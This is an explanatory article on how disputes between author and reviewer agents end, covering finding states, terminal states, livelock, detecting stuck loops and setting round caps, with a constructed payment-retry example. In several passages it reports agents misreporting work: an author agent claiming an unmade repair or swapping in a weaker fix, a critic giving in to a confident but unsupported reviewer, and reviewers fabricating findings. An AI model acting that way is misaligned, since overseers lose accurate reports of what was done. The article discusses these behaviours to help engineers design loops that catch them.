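# How disputes between author and reviewer agents end: round limits, escalation and default outcomes

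## What an author–reviewer dispute loop is and the ways it can end

Many systems built on language models now divide a piece of work between two agents. An agent is a language model running inside a program that gives it instructions and often tools, such as the ability to read files or run tests. The author agent writes and revises something, such as code, a text or a plan. The reviewer agent inspects the result and raises objections. An ordinary program called the orchestrator carries messages between them and enforces the stopping rules. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) treats this arrangement as a standard way to get better output than a model produces in a single pass. Sometimes the agents disagree about an objection and neither gives way. The loop is then a dispute, and the stopping rule determines what happens to the work.

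In each round of the loop, the author agent submits a draft and the reviewer agent returns a list of findings, each a single objection. The reviewer marks some findings as blocking, meaning they should stop the work from being accepted. The author agent answers every finding by changing the work or arguing that the finding is wrong. The orchestrator then decides whether to begin another round.

The decision to continue or stop the loop usually belongs outside both agents. In the system described in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), a process outside the model starts each round with a fresh session, stores a summary afterwards and decides whether to continue. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a drafting agent with two checkers, one that tests claims against the sources and one that scores quality from 0 to 100. A shared record holds the drafts, the verdicts and the number of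 iterations, so the count does not depend on what the agents remember of the conversation.

### A constructed example: the payment retry

In a constructed example, an online shop needs a function that charges a customer's card through an outside payment provider. The author agent's instructions include a rule that the shop must never charge anyone twice. The reviewer agent's reliability checklist requires every network call to retry automatically after a failure. The author agent's draft sends the charge request once and reports the payment as failed if no answer comes within ten seconds.

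In round one, the reviewer agent finds that the log entry for a failed payment lacks the order number and that the payment call has no automatic retry, so a brief network problem loses a sale. It marks the missing retry as blocking. The author agent adds the order number but refuses to add the retry. It argues that when no reply arrives, the provider may still have taken the money, so a second request could charge the customer again.

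In round two, the reviewer agent confirms the order number and insists on the retry. It points out that many providers recognise a repeated request by a unique key that the caller attaches, and ignore the repeat. The author agent replies that nothing in the project's files shows whether this provider does so, and leaves the call unchanged. The tests cannot settle this because they replace the provider with a stand-in that always answers.

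A retry is safe only if the provider recognises repeated requests, and neither agent has the document they would need to check this. If both agents repeated their positions in a third round and the code did not change, they would be in a standoff.

### What can happen to a finding

An orchestrator needs a state for each finding, because a single state for the whole loop would not show that half of this dispute is over. A finding is open when the reviewer agent first raises it. It becomes fixed when the author agent changes the work and the reviewer agent reads the new version and accepts the change. It becomes contested when the author agent answers with a reason and changes nothing. After two rounds of the payment case, the order-number finding is fixed and the retry finding is contested.

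A contested finding is fixed if the author agent gives in, withdrawn if the reviewer agent takes back its objection, and dismissed if a rule or a third party overrules the reviewer agent. It is escalated while it waits for an arbiter, a model or person with authority to decide the dispute.

Withdrawal and dismissal both remove an objection, but storing them as the same outcome loses information. No agent still supports a withdrawn objection, whereas the reviewer agent may still support a dismissed one. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) separates the two in a system where six reviewer agents comment on research papers. A comment is dropped if at least three of the five other reviewers oppose it, regardless of whether its proposer still supports it. The remaining comments go back to their proposers, who keep, revise or withdraw them.

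The label "fixed" can also be wrong, since an author agent can claim a repair it has not made. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a test built from real peer reviews and the authors' replies, in which a model must label each concern as resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. Several of the replies substitute a weaker experiment for the one the reviewer requested. In the payment case, the author agent would be doing something similar if it added a log line for timeouts and declared the retry finding dealt with.

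*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) gives a practical example of such a record. Before re-examining an issue, the organisers' system links it to the earlier evidence, the authors' reply and the versions of the files they revised. One agent checks the authors' explanation against the code and stops treating a finding as unresolved if it proves mistaken. Another recommends whether to close the issue and flags cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Human reviewers make the final decision on closure.

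### How the loop as a whole ends

The terminal state is the recorded reason a loop ended. Six are enough for most designs: agreement, cap reached, no progress, budget spent, escalated and error. The cap is the largest number of rounds the orchestrator allows, and the budget is a limit on money, time or tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). A loop should count as ending in agreement only when the reviewer agent has read the whole latest version and finished its review, and every blocking finding is fixed or withdrawn.

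Other designers list similar outcomes under different names. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines five outcomes for a loop in which one component attempts a task and an independent check passes or rejects the result. The first component cannot alter the check. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) proposes named end states for coding loops in general. Anthropic's *stop reasons* page lists the result types that its agent software returns for one agent's run. The table shows which outcomes roughly correspond.

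| Terminal state | What ended the loop | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Macedo | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Every blocking finding is fixed or withdrawn | DONE | success | success |
| Cap reached | The allowed rounds ran out | HALT | exhausted | error_max_turns |
| No progress | Rounds went by and nothing changed | HALT | stalled | none |
| Budget spent | Money, time or tokens ran out | HALT | exhausted | error_max_budget_usd |
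| Escalated | An arbiter now has the question | PAUSE | blocked | none |
| Error | The loop could not do its job | ERROR | none | error_during_execution |

The match is inexact in places. Anthropic's "success" describes a single agent's run, so a reviewer agent's run can count as a success even if the reviewer rejected the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues also include an outcome for a person using a kill switch, and Macedo includes one for a loop that found nothing to do.

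Of the five outcomes in *Bounded Loops*, only DONE is a claim about the quality of the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly counts a loop as successful only if it ends with the verifier confirming that the goal was met. Reaching a cap shows that the agents used their allotted chances without settling. The work may be excellent, and in the payment case the author agent may well be right, but the loop has not established that. The default outcome is what the orchestrator does with the work at this point, and choosing it is separate from recording why the loop stopped.

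Common practice does not clearly separate the two. According to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, a loop usually runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns its last output. If the payment loop had a cap of two, it would return a function that still had no retry, and a program that later received the file could not tell that a blocking finding was unresolved. Macedo's rule is that an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. He read fifty loops in a public catalogue and found that 74 per cent name their end states. This is one person's reading of one catalogue, so it does not give a rate for loops in general.

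An error differs from a reached cap because the review machinery has failed and the quality of the work remains unknown. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) describe their software, which has one company's model review the finished answers of another's. They found three ways in which it had treated failed reviews as completed. It had accepted a clean-looking verdict from a reviewer that received as little as 1 per cent of the material, a review that was cancelled while the process was shutting down, and a review whose process exited with a failure code after printing a well-formed verdict. They discovered the failure-code defect after they had begun collecting data for a preregistered study. The software had not stored the exit codes, so they could not tell which of 25 formal observations the defect had affected. They set all 25 aside and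 restarted the count.

These faults are in one program, but any orchestrator can make the same mistake. Suppose the reviewer agent's process crashes in round two of the payment case and returns nothing. An orchestrator that treats the empty reply as "no findings" will record agreement and release the code with the retry question unresolved.

Reporting bad work as impossible to judge also does harm. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that 24 of their own checking programs did this whenever the work was empty or malformed. Agents that produced a broken file were therefore cut off when they should have been told to repair it. The error also distorted the team's measurement of how often the checks let bad work through. Of 233 samples the team had damaged on purpose, 84 were recorded as "not judged" and excluded from the calculation, so the rate for the rest looked perfect.

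Agreement can be misleading because one agent may just give in. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) studied a system in which a critic agent had to audit a reviewer agent's review before anyone edited the code. The reviewer was defending its own text, much as an author agent does. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later verified by hand. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out a real bug.

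On 100 real code changes, the reviewer and critic together scored 0.457, while a single reviewer working alone scored 0.495. Another model assigned the scores by how well the reviews matched those of human reviewers, with 1 being a perfect match. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to state whether its disagreement rested on cited code or on a more general concern, and required the reviewer to answer a general concern with code. The pair's score rose to 0.533. The differences are modest, and resemblance to human comments is not the same as correctness, but the results give a reason to store the grounds on which a finding closed. As a similar safeguard, the instructions for the peer-review test in *Aligning Autoresearch* forbid treating a reviewer's declared satisfaction as proof that a concern is resolved.

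### Deadlock, and what usually happens instead

People often call a stuck pair of agents deadlocked, but the word has a narrower meaning in computing. Course notes from the University of Virginia define deadlock as a cycle of agents, each holding a resource and waiting for another to release one before it releases its own. "Agent" there means any process that acts, and a resource might be a lock on a file.

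EBSCO, a reference publisher, credits the four conditions for deadlock to 1971 work by the computer scientist Edward G. Coffman. Mutual exclusion means that a process using a resource can shut others out. Hold-and-wait means that a process keeps the resources it has while it waits for more. No preemption means that nothing can take a resource away by force, and circular wait means that the processes wait on one another in a closed chain.

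The University of Virginia notes call the four deadlock conditions necessary but not sufficient, while the University of Illinois' *No, you can't always get what you want* gives a proof that deadlock occurs if and only if all four hold. The difference seems to come from how they word circular wait. The Virginia notes require only that a cycle be possible, while the Illinois proof assumes that one exists.

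The payment dispute fails this test because neither agent is blocked. The reviewer agent requests changed code and the author agent requests that the finding be withdrawn, which resembles a circle, but each answers whenever its turn comes, and the orchestrator can stop either one at any moment. A better word is livelock, which the Virginia notes use for agents that move between states without making progress. tianpan.co's *The Agentic Deadlock* (2026), a blog post, describes a writer agent told to sound casual and an editor agent told to enforce a professional tone, which pass the same text back and forth until the money runs out. The post notes that this is not a classical deadlock, because nothing is locked. *AstroReview* (2025) reports something similar in a system that refines telescope proposals, where the generator sometimes made only near-duplicate edits and the reviewer sometimes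 repeated essentially the same comments.

Agents can deadlock in the strict sense when they share resources and act at the same time. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests five agents on the Dining Philosophers, a classic puzzle in which each diner needs two forks and shares each fork with a neighbour. When all the agents acted at once, between 25 and 90 per cent of episodes ended in deadlock, depending on the model. When they took turns, three of the five models tested never deadlocked. The other two, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, failed in 60 and 25 per cent of episodes, mostly because they kept choosing to wait until they reached the step limit, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. Newer models have since replaced all five. The turn-taking result is the closer comparison for an author–reviewer loop, which takes turns by design, and most failures there were timeouts in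 which no agent was blocked by the others.

An engineering rule can prevent a real deadlock, for instance by requiring every process to acquire locks in the same order. No such rule helps with the payment retry, where the agents are free to act but disagree about what to do.

### Why two agents may never agree

Language model agents can fail to agree even when they have no conflict of interest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one number, with no agent having a stake in which number won. With no saboteur in the group, 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and most of the failures were groups that ran out of rounds. The two models tested were small, and the larger did far better (67.4 against 15.8 per cent), so the figures are weak evidence about how a pair of strong models would do.

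Author and reviewer agents are often set up in ways that put them in conflict. Their instructions may contradict each other, as the ban on double charges and the retry checklist do, or they may have read different material. Designers sometimes give agents different material on purpose, as in *Artificial Organisations*, where the checkers work under different limits on what they may see. A checker that has read other documents can be right based on what it has read and still be impossible to persuade.

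Some disputes are over questions that no available test can settle. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, distinguish loops that end when an outside check passes, such as a test suite, from loops that end on a subjective judgement of quality. Macedo argues that goals of pure judgement should not go into a loop at all, because there is no reproducible check to stop on. The retry question falls somewhere between. Its answer is in the provider's documentation, but to the agents in the loop it looks like a matter of opinion.

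Finally, the reviewer agent may always find something to raise. In another of Qiu and Gill's cases, the reviewer listed one real bug with two or three tentative concerns, and the critic endorsed them all and added a speculative one. The scoring model judged three of the five resulting comments to be fabricated. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study in which human developers rejected 56.3 per cent of 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool. Their reasons included that comments were false alarms, out of scope or at odds with the project's practice. Some of the rejected comments may have been right, but if even half of the rejections were justified, an author agent facing such a reviewer would have good reason to contest more than a quarter of the comments it receives. A loop that ends only when the reviewer has nothing left to raise might then not end.

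## Telling a stuck dispute from one that is still moving

An orchestrator that only counts rounds gives every dispute the same number of turns, whether the agents are getting closer to an answer or repeating themselves. To stop a stuck dispute early or let a productive one continue, it needs evidence of progress. That evidence has to come from the log, which holds each version of the work, the findings from each review and the author agent's replies.

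A dispute is still moving as long as something that could settle it is changing. The author agent may revise the work, either agent may shift its position, or one of them may bring in a new fact. In round two of the payment case, the dispute is still moving even though the code around the retry stays the same, because each agent makes an argument it had not used before.

The amount of activity in the log is a poor guide to whether a dispute is still moving. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examines 60 code changes written by agents and gives each one a main reason for its outcome. The successful changes had concrete feedback and revisions that converged on acceptance, while repeated revision without convergence was not enough.

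### Four patterns in the log

In a standoff, the same finding appears round after round and the file does not change. But an unchanged file can also mean that the author agent ignored the finding. This happened at first in a review loop run by the developer joshtronic (2026), where the working agent did nothing and its inaction led to an escalation. Once the agent always replied, the reviewer had more information. An orchestrator should therefore record a standoff only when the author agent has given a reason for leaving the work unchanged.

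A dispute that oscillates still produces changes. Suppose the payment author gives in and adds the retry. A reviewer agent in a fresh session, with no memory of the earlier rounds, sees code that retries a charge and flags the risk of charging twice. The author agent removes the retry, and the next review asks for it again. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a paper on code-repair loops, Gao, Yang and Yang conclude that iteration supplies proposals but not reliability. They store checkpoints and certify the work again after each change. Daniel Vaughan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, concludes more bluntly that unrestricted looping destroys solutions the agent has already found.

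A dispute can also be stuck when each review raises new findings, even though the author agent fixes everything and no objection comes back. In *The Never‑Ending AI Code Review*, the developer Victoria describes fixing the 12 problems that an AI review had found in her project. The next run found 8 more and the one after that 5, and she grew suspicious after the sixth run. She offers two explanations. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same code and instructions can produce different reviews. A review also tends to focus on one theme, which was architecture in her first run, performance in the second and security in the third. AI Tinkerers, a community for developers, lists a talk by someone whose review still turned up new reasons not to release the code after thirteen passes. The speaker's remedy, a tool called Loopbreaker, sets the list of required behaviours in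 advance and attaches evidence to each.

In the fourth pattern, two or more reviewers see the same fault but ask for different repairs, and the author agent cannot satisfy them all. In the payment case, three reviewers might agree that a brief network failure loses a sale. One wants a retry with a unique key, another wants the program to check with the provider whether the first charge went through, and a third wants a member of staff to check each failed payment.

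The table shows how four rounds of the constructed payment case might look under each pattern.

| Pattern | Open blocking findings, rounds 1 to 4 | The code | The findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Unchanged | Missing retry every time |
| Oscillation | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Retry added, removed, added | Missing retry and double charge by turns |
| Steady supply | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Something new each round | Never the same twice |
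| Incompatible fixes | 1, 3, 3, 3 | The same few lines rewritten | One fault, three requested repairs |

### The Contrast Security run

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* gives the best-documented example of the fourth pattern. It describes a single run, and the company sells security software. Shane Schisler, the engineer who wrote it, says that most of the other runs in the same series converge, but gives no figures.

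The author agent had to build a safer way for users to change the email address on their account. The application would check the user's password, send a confirmation token to the existing address and change the address only when the user submitted the token, which expired after 24 hours. The agent built this as specified but left in place an older route that accepted updates to any part of the user record, including the email address, and applied them immediately, without the new confirmation.

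In the first review, the security reviewer reported the bypass as one blocking finding. The author agent then made the old route return an error for any request containing an email field. This broke other parts of the program, which sent the whole user record with every update.

The author agent repaired the breakage in round two but apparently reopened the hole, since four reviewers, covering security, access control, architecture and code quality, raised the bypass again. There were now seven blocking findings. The loop ended after a third round and about half an hour of agent time, with the bypass still there and 37 findings unresolved, 7 of them blocking. Schisler describes this as an exit on budget. The budget was the number of rounds, so the terminal state is "cap reached".

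All the reviewers agreed that the bypass was real, but one told the author agent to "reject" email changes on the old route, another to "strip" the email field and a third to "ignore" it. Rejecting returns an error, stripping accepts the request and drops the field, and ignoring accepts the request without assigning the new address. The last two differ in the code but look the same to whoever sent the request, because in both cases the update succeeds and the address stays as it was. Round one had already shown that rejecting broke the program, so the log contained the information needed to choose.

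The author agent received a flat list of parallel findings, with nothing to show that several of them were answers to one problem. Schisler also blames the repair itself, which required one function to respect a security rule implemented in another, while the agent revised one file at a time. Both explanations are plausible, and one run is not enough to distinguish between them.

### Counting blocking findings

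Schisler's main recommendation is to hand a run to a person if the number of blocking findings has not fallen between the last two rounds. In his own run the count went from one to seven and stayed there, so the rule would have stopped the loop after the second review. It would also stop all four constructed payment loops. The rule is therefore a useful general alarm, but the orchestrator cannot use it to identify the pattern.

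Duplicate findings inflate the count. Part of the jump from one to seven came from extra reviewers describing the fault that the security reviewer had already found. If the orchestrator had counted distinct faults, the number might have stayed at or near one, which is still no progress but a much smaller deterioration.

The count also varies when the code has not changed. Victoria cites an experiment by Semgrep, a code-analysis company, in which three identical security reviews of the same code returned 3, 6 and then 11 findings. With a reviewer that noisy, a rise from one round to the next may not be caused by the author agent's latest revision.

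A rule that requires the count to fall every round can stop a long audit too early. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, describes an agent that changed 189 files of a large program and then checked its own code against a written specification, using a fresh session for each pass. The corrections per pass were 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0. Schisler's rule would have stopped the audit after the second pass, with 94 of the 116 corrections still to come. A more patient rule that waited for a new lowest count would also have worked poorly, because the count reached 2 at the fifth pass and did not go below that for the next ten, during which the agent made 62 corrections.

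Abenhaïm's case shows that the number of faults found can rise in a loop that still finishes, but it is limited as a comparison. The same agent audited and repaired the code, so no second party could dispute anything, and the counts do not separate serious faults from small ones. The evidence that the result was good is Abenhaïm's own use of the software, with no bug observed in roughly thirty sessions.

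A falling count can mislead in the other direction. Victoria's counts of 12, 8 and 5 would pass Schisler's test each time. Yet her six reviews together missed two critical vulnerabilities, one of them a database exposed to the outside without a password. She found both with a more structured review that went through the project one module at a time.

The count is more informative when the orchestrator separates recurring findings from new ones. Recurring findings point to a standoff, an oscillation or a failed repair. If nearly all the findings are new, the author agent is probably doing its job, but the reviewer agent may never run out of findings.

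### Recognising a finding that returns

Schisler's second marker is the same finding coming up in two consecutive rounds. It catches standoffs, and also incompatible fixes if the orchestrator can tell that the differently worded requests concern one fault. It misses the simplest oscillation, because the missing retry comes up in rounds one and three and the double charge in rounds two and four. To catch that, the orchestrator has to compare each new finding with those from every earlier round, including findings it has recorded as fixed.

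An issue can also easily appear in two consecutive rounds without the dispute being stuck. The payment reviewer raises the missing retry in rounds one and two, as one would expect from a reviewer that has read a refusal and is not persuaded. A stricter test would count a repeat only if neither agent has added a reason or evidence since the previous round. Under that test, the payment dispute becomes a standoff in round three.

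All of this assumes that the orchestrator can recognise a finding when the reviewer agent rewords it. The two main ways to do this are to compare findings by location and by wording.

Matching by place requires the reviewer agent to attach each finding to a particular piece of the work. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), the reviewing agent submits a code snippet with every comment. Because the agent may copy the snippet imprecisely, ordinary software works out the line numbers in three stages, each a fallback for the one before. Over several rounds, a snippet or function name is a more reliable identifier than a line number, which changes whenever a line is added above it.

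*AstroReview*, a system for refining telescope proposals, requires its reviewers to quote the exact passage that concerns them. The developers added this requirement after an author agent without a quoted passage tended to edit unrelated sections, sometimes damaging correct text. Vague findings can thus cause new findings in the next round and make the old ones harder to track.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, match text by wording in a way that could be adapted to review comments, although they used it to merge labels for types of failure. They put the text in a standard form, dropped common words such as "the" and compared the rest. One of their measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. They also checked whether one label contained the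 other and used a score that tolerates small differences in phrasing. They grouped labels that fitted none of their categories by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In the discussion under her post, Victoria praises a reader's simpler version, which uses a standard text-comparison tool to remove duplicates that differ in length and detail.

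In the payment example, word overlap scores a different finding as more similar to the original than a reworded version of the same finding. Without common words, the original, "The payment call has no automatic retry", reduces to *payment*, *call*, *automatic* and *retry*. In the next round the reviewer agent might write "Charge request lacks retry after network failure", which reduces to six words. This is the same finding, but the two versions share only one of nine distinct words, a similarity of 0.11. A separate finding, "The payment call has no automatic alert", shares three of five distinct words with the original and scores 0.6.

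Word overlap is even less reliable when a dispute oscillates between opposite demands. Many lists of common words to ignore include "no", so "The payment call has no automatic retry" and "The payment call has an automatic retry" reduce to the same four words and score a perfect 1. An orchestrator relying on this measure would merge the two complaints into one finding and record an oscillation as a standoff. Matching complaints by place does not help either, since both concern the same line.

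A workable design probably combines the methods. The orchestrator gives every finding an identifier and shows the reviewer agent the existing list, so the reviewer can mark an objection as a continuation of an earlier one. It then compares the location and wording of objections to catch repeats the reviewer failed to mark. For each match, it should store the requested change as well as the location, because the requested change distinguishes "add the retry" from "remove the retry".

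### Lines that change back

The orchestrator can detect oscillation without relying on the wording of the dispute. If the author agent adds the retry in one round and deletes it in the next, the function returns to an earlier state, which the orchestrator can find by comparing the latest version with every previous one. Comparing hashes, short codes computed from the text of a file, makes this quick because identical versions have the same hash. When a revision changes several things at once, the orchestrator can check whether it deletes lines that an earlier revision added in response to a finding.

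This signal can miss a reversal that is written differently. The author agent might write the first retry as a loop and the second as a library call, so no line returns to its former state. The findings would still alternate between the missing retry and the double charge.

Some reversals are correct. In the Contrast Security run, undoing the hard rejection was a reasonable response to the broken program, but the bypass should then have been closed another way. A reverted line is therefore a reason to show both agents the two findings together, which a loop with fresh sessions would otherwise never do. If they reverse the change again after seeing both findings, the dispute is stuck.

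### Drafts that stop changing

Nearly identical successive drafts are another sign that a dispute is stuck. *AstroReview* has the most explicit rule of this kind, called the decision gate. After each cycle, the gate converts the new draft and the previous one into lists of numbers and measures their cosine similarity, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A similarity above 0.90 counts as an insubstantial revision, and a gain of less than one point in the reviewer agent's score counts as stagnation. The loop stops when both conditions hold, or after three iterations.

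The developers require both conditions because chance variation in the model's output could satisfy either one alone. A reviewer agent might happen to give the same score twice while the draft is improving, or an author agent might make only superficial edits in one round, a habit the developers call "model inertia", while the score is still changing.

The system's own results support the caution about scores. The first revision raised the acceptance rate from about 33 to 99 per cent, but the mean score moved by only 0.99 points. That is just under the one-point threshold, so a test based on scores alone would have classed the average proposal as stagnant during the most productive revision. The second revision moved the mean by 0.09 points and the acceptance rate by less than one percentage point. These acceptance rates come from the system's own reviewer agent, which rejected only 58 per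 cent of deliberately degraded proposals in a separate test. They are reasonable evidence that the reviewer agent stopped asking for many changes, but weaker evidence that the proposals were good.

As the developers state the rule, the loop ends once the drafts are nearly the same and the score is flat. This contradicts their claim that measuring overlap forces substantive changes before the process can finish. In the payment case, the author agent submits an identical function in round three and the reviewer agent gives it the same low score. Both conditions hold, so the loop stops just as it would if the reviewer agent were satisfied. Unchanged drafts show that movement has stopped, but not whether the agents agree or are stuck. Rules that stop a loop when its drafts stop changing in meaning have the same problem.

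Similarity scores can also miss important changes in code. Adding three lines that retry a charge could leave a forty-line function with a score well above 0.90 against its previous version, even though those lines determine whether a customer is charged twice.

The remedy is to use the gate to detect that a dispute has stopped moving, then read the findings to learn why. If a blocking finding is still open or contested, the terminal state is "no progress", not "agreement".

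Qiu and Gill go further and ask for positive evidence. Their instructions for the reviewer and critic let the agents finish only if the reviewer reports no flaws in its first review of the current version and the critic accepts that review at once. Any flaw, or any argument between the two, sends the work back for editing and a fresh review. A draft can't pass this test just by staying unchanged. The test also needs a round cap in case the reviewer keeps finding flaws.

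### How often agent systems fail to stop

Complaints about endless review loops are easy to find, but it is hard to estimate from them how often such loops occur. Four Signals' *AI Review Loops Don't Always Stabilise* (2026) is a typical example. It is a news listing, dated 26 August, for an article by Kevin Mahoney on his personal website. The listing's summary infers his argument from the title, so it is evidence of little more than that the complaint exists.

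The best-known attempt to count such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. Three of its 14 failure types concern loops that repeat or end badly. Repeating steps already taken made up 15.7 per cent of the failures recorded, not recognising when to stop made up 12.4 per cent, and stopping too early made up 6.2 per cent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists identical rates for its own runs, which suggests it copied the MAST figures, so the two should count as one study. The figures describe models that newer ones have since replaced.

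In a post written with IBM Research, the MAST team (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied its taxonomy to agents that use newer models to diagnose faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash showed 2.6 types of failure per run and GPT-OSS-120B showed 5.3. The team judged that confusion about when to stop was still a critical bottleneck. They advise developers to put the exit conditions in ordinary code instead of leaving the decision to the model. In an author–reviewer loop, applying those conditions is the orchestrator's job.

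Repetition by itself is weak evidence of failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, 71 per cent of one group of Gemini 3 Flash runs and 59 per cent of the other contained repeated steps, and the higher figure is apparently for the successful runs. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, looked for local errors, including redundant actions, in 1,828 recorded runs, more than half of them from the MAST collection. They found at least one in 54.3 per cent of the successful runs and 75.2 per cent of the failed ones. An alarm that fired at the first repeated step would interrupt many loops that were going to succeed.

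Pitre and colleagues studied something closer to a stuck dispute, in which agents debate an answer over several rounds. Of 3,211 failed debates, 94.9 per cent contained a failure to recover from an error or accept a correction, and 83.4 per cent contained a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too early. Of a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2 per cent also contained at least one error. The clearest difference was that a mistaken view of the problem persisted in 60 per cent of the failed debates and 8 per cent of the successful ones. The debaters were mostly small or medium-sized open models and had no fixed author or reviewer, so the rates do not apply to a pair like the payment agents. None of these studies measures how often such a pair gets stuck.

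The detection method may carry over. Pitre and colleagues trained a model on 304 debates to predict whether certain failures would appear in the next round. The model used no message text, only signs such as disagreement, changes of answer, oscillation and the agents' stated confidence. An orchestrator that stores the state of every finding already has close equivalents of the first three. The team reports very high recall, meaning that the model detected nearly all of these failures. The rate of false alarms matters just as much to a designer, because each one cuts off a dispute that the agents might have settled themselves.

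## Setting a limit on rounds

An orchestrator needs a limit on rounds even if it also watches for stuck disputes, because a reviewer agent may raise something new every time, and then there is no repeated finding or unchanged draft to detect. Sahil Shrivastava's *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* combines four stopping checks, but its proof that every loop ends relies only on the round limit, which no setting can switch off.

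Besides choosing the maximum number of rounds, the designer has to decide whether the limit applies to each finding or to the whole loop, whether the loop may stop early when progress ends, and whether the reviewer agent may raise new blocking findings after the first round.

### What the cap counts

A cap on the whole loop is easy to enforce, but it leaves fewer rounds for late findings than for early ones. Suppose the payment loop has a cap of three, and in round three the reviewer agent notices that the new log entry also records the customer's card number. The author agent gets one reply to this serious finding, although the retry has had three rounds.

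A cap on each finding allows every objection the same number of exchanges. With a limit of two, the orchestrator would close discussion of the retry after round two, record the finding as contested and tell the reviewer agent not to raise it again. The loop could then move on to the card number. For this to work, the orchestrator has to recognize a finding that has been reworded. It also needs a rule for oscillation, where two findings alternate and each is counted only every other round. Once the orchestrator detects such a pair, it should count both findings against one limit.

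A cap on exchanges per finding does not limit the whole loop, because each new finding brings a new allowance. A careful design limits both the exchanges per finding and the total number of rounds, for example to two and five.

A round ends with the author agent's reply, so a loop that stops at its cap returns a revision that the reviewer agent hasn't read. *FormaTheoria* (2026) is a system whose agents translate published mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A section that its reviewer rejects *r* times needs *r* + 1 reviews. An author–reviewer loop likewise needs a closing review after its last round. In that review, the reviewer agent should only mark existing findings as fixed or open and report any damage from the final revision. If there is damage, the orchestrator can go back to the previous version.

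### Disputes that more rounds cannot settle

A simple model with invented figures shows how each round settles fewer disputes than the one before. Suppose 10 per cent of disputes can never settle because, as with the payment retry, neither agent has the document that would decide them. Each round settles 60 per cent of the other disputes still open. The share open after *n* rounds is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4ⁿ.

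| After round | Disputes still open | Open disputes that can never settle | Chance that one more round settles an open dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 22% | 47% |
| 2 | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| 3 | 16% | 63% | 22% |
| 4 | 12% | 81% | 11% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% | 5% |

In this model, extra rounds become less useful even though the agents stay just as good at settling disputes, because the disputes that can settle drop out and leave those that can't. After round three, about 63 per cent of the remaining disputes can never settle, and after round five about 92 per cent.

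With a cap of three rounds, 16 out of 100 disputes go to the default outcome or an arbiter. Raising the cap to five would settle about five of those 16 but add 28 rounds in total. That could still be worthwhile if rounds use few resources and the arbiter is a busy person.

A designer can estimate both figures by running a sample of disputes with a high round limit. The share still open after five or six rounds approximates the share that will never settle, and the early rounds show how quickly the others settle. But the model counts a dispute as settled when either side gives way, so it does not show whether the side that was right won.

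### What extra rounds have gained in practice

The closest real counterpart to the settling model is code repair, where a failing test takes the reviewer's place. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models 164 programming problems from a standard benchmark, returned the error message after each failure and allowed up to four repairs. The models failed 229 times in total on the first attempt. The first repair round fixed 78 of those failures, the second 21, the third 16 and the fourth 4, leaving 110 unfixed.

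The invented 60 per cent is roughly in line with these counts. The first repair fixed 66 per cent of the problems that were eventually solved, and the second fixed about half of the rest. The assumed 10 per cent that never settle looks far too low for this setting, where 48 per cent were still failing after four repairs. Of the failures left after the first repair, 73 per cent were not fixed in any later round, which supports a lower cap than the model gives.

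Arimbur concludes that two repair rounds achieve 76 to 95 per cent of the available gain. The benchmark is fairly easy, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. An error message is also harder to dispute than a reviewer agent's opinion.

The kind of fault also matters. The models repaired about 77 per cent of errors caused by an undefined name, where the error message identifies the problem, but only about 45 per cent of those where the program ran but gave the wrong answer. A loop may therefore need only one exchange for a finding like the missing order number, and a little longer for one that requires reasoning about what the code should do.

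*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the common limits of three and five repairs. The study ran four existing coding tools and a plain chat baseline with three low-cost models, allowed up to ten repairs and measured the share of tasks completed after each. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and repairs beyond the fifth to seventh added little.

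The tools differed a lot, however. In the plain chat loop, the fourth repair still raised the completion rate by 12.7 per cent of its previous value. In a tool that received the tests at the start, the second repair added only 0.7 per cent. The curves kept similar shapes when the team changed the model, so they concluded that the design of the loop and its feedback mattered more than the choice of model. A cap borrowed from another tool may therefore be wrong even if both use the same model. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, and they warn that stronger models may need fewer repairs.

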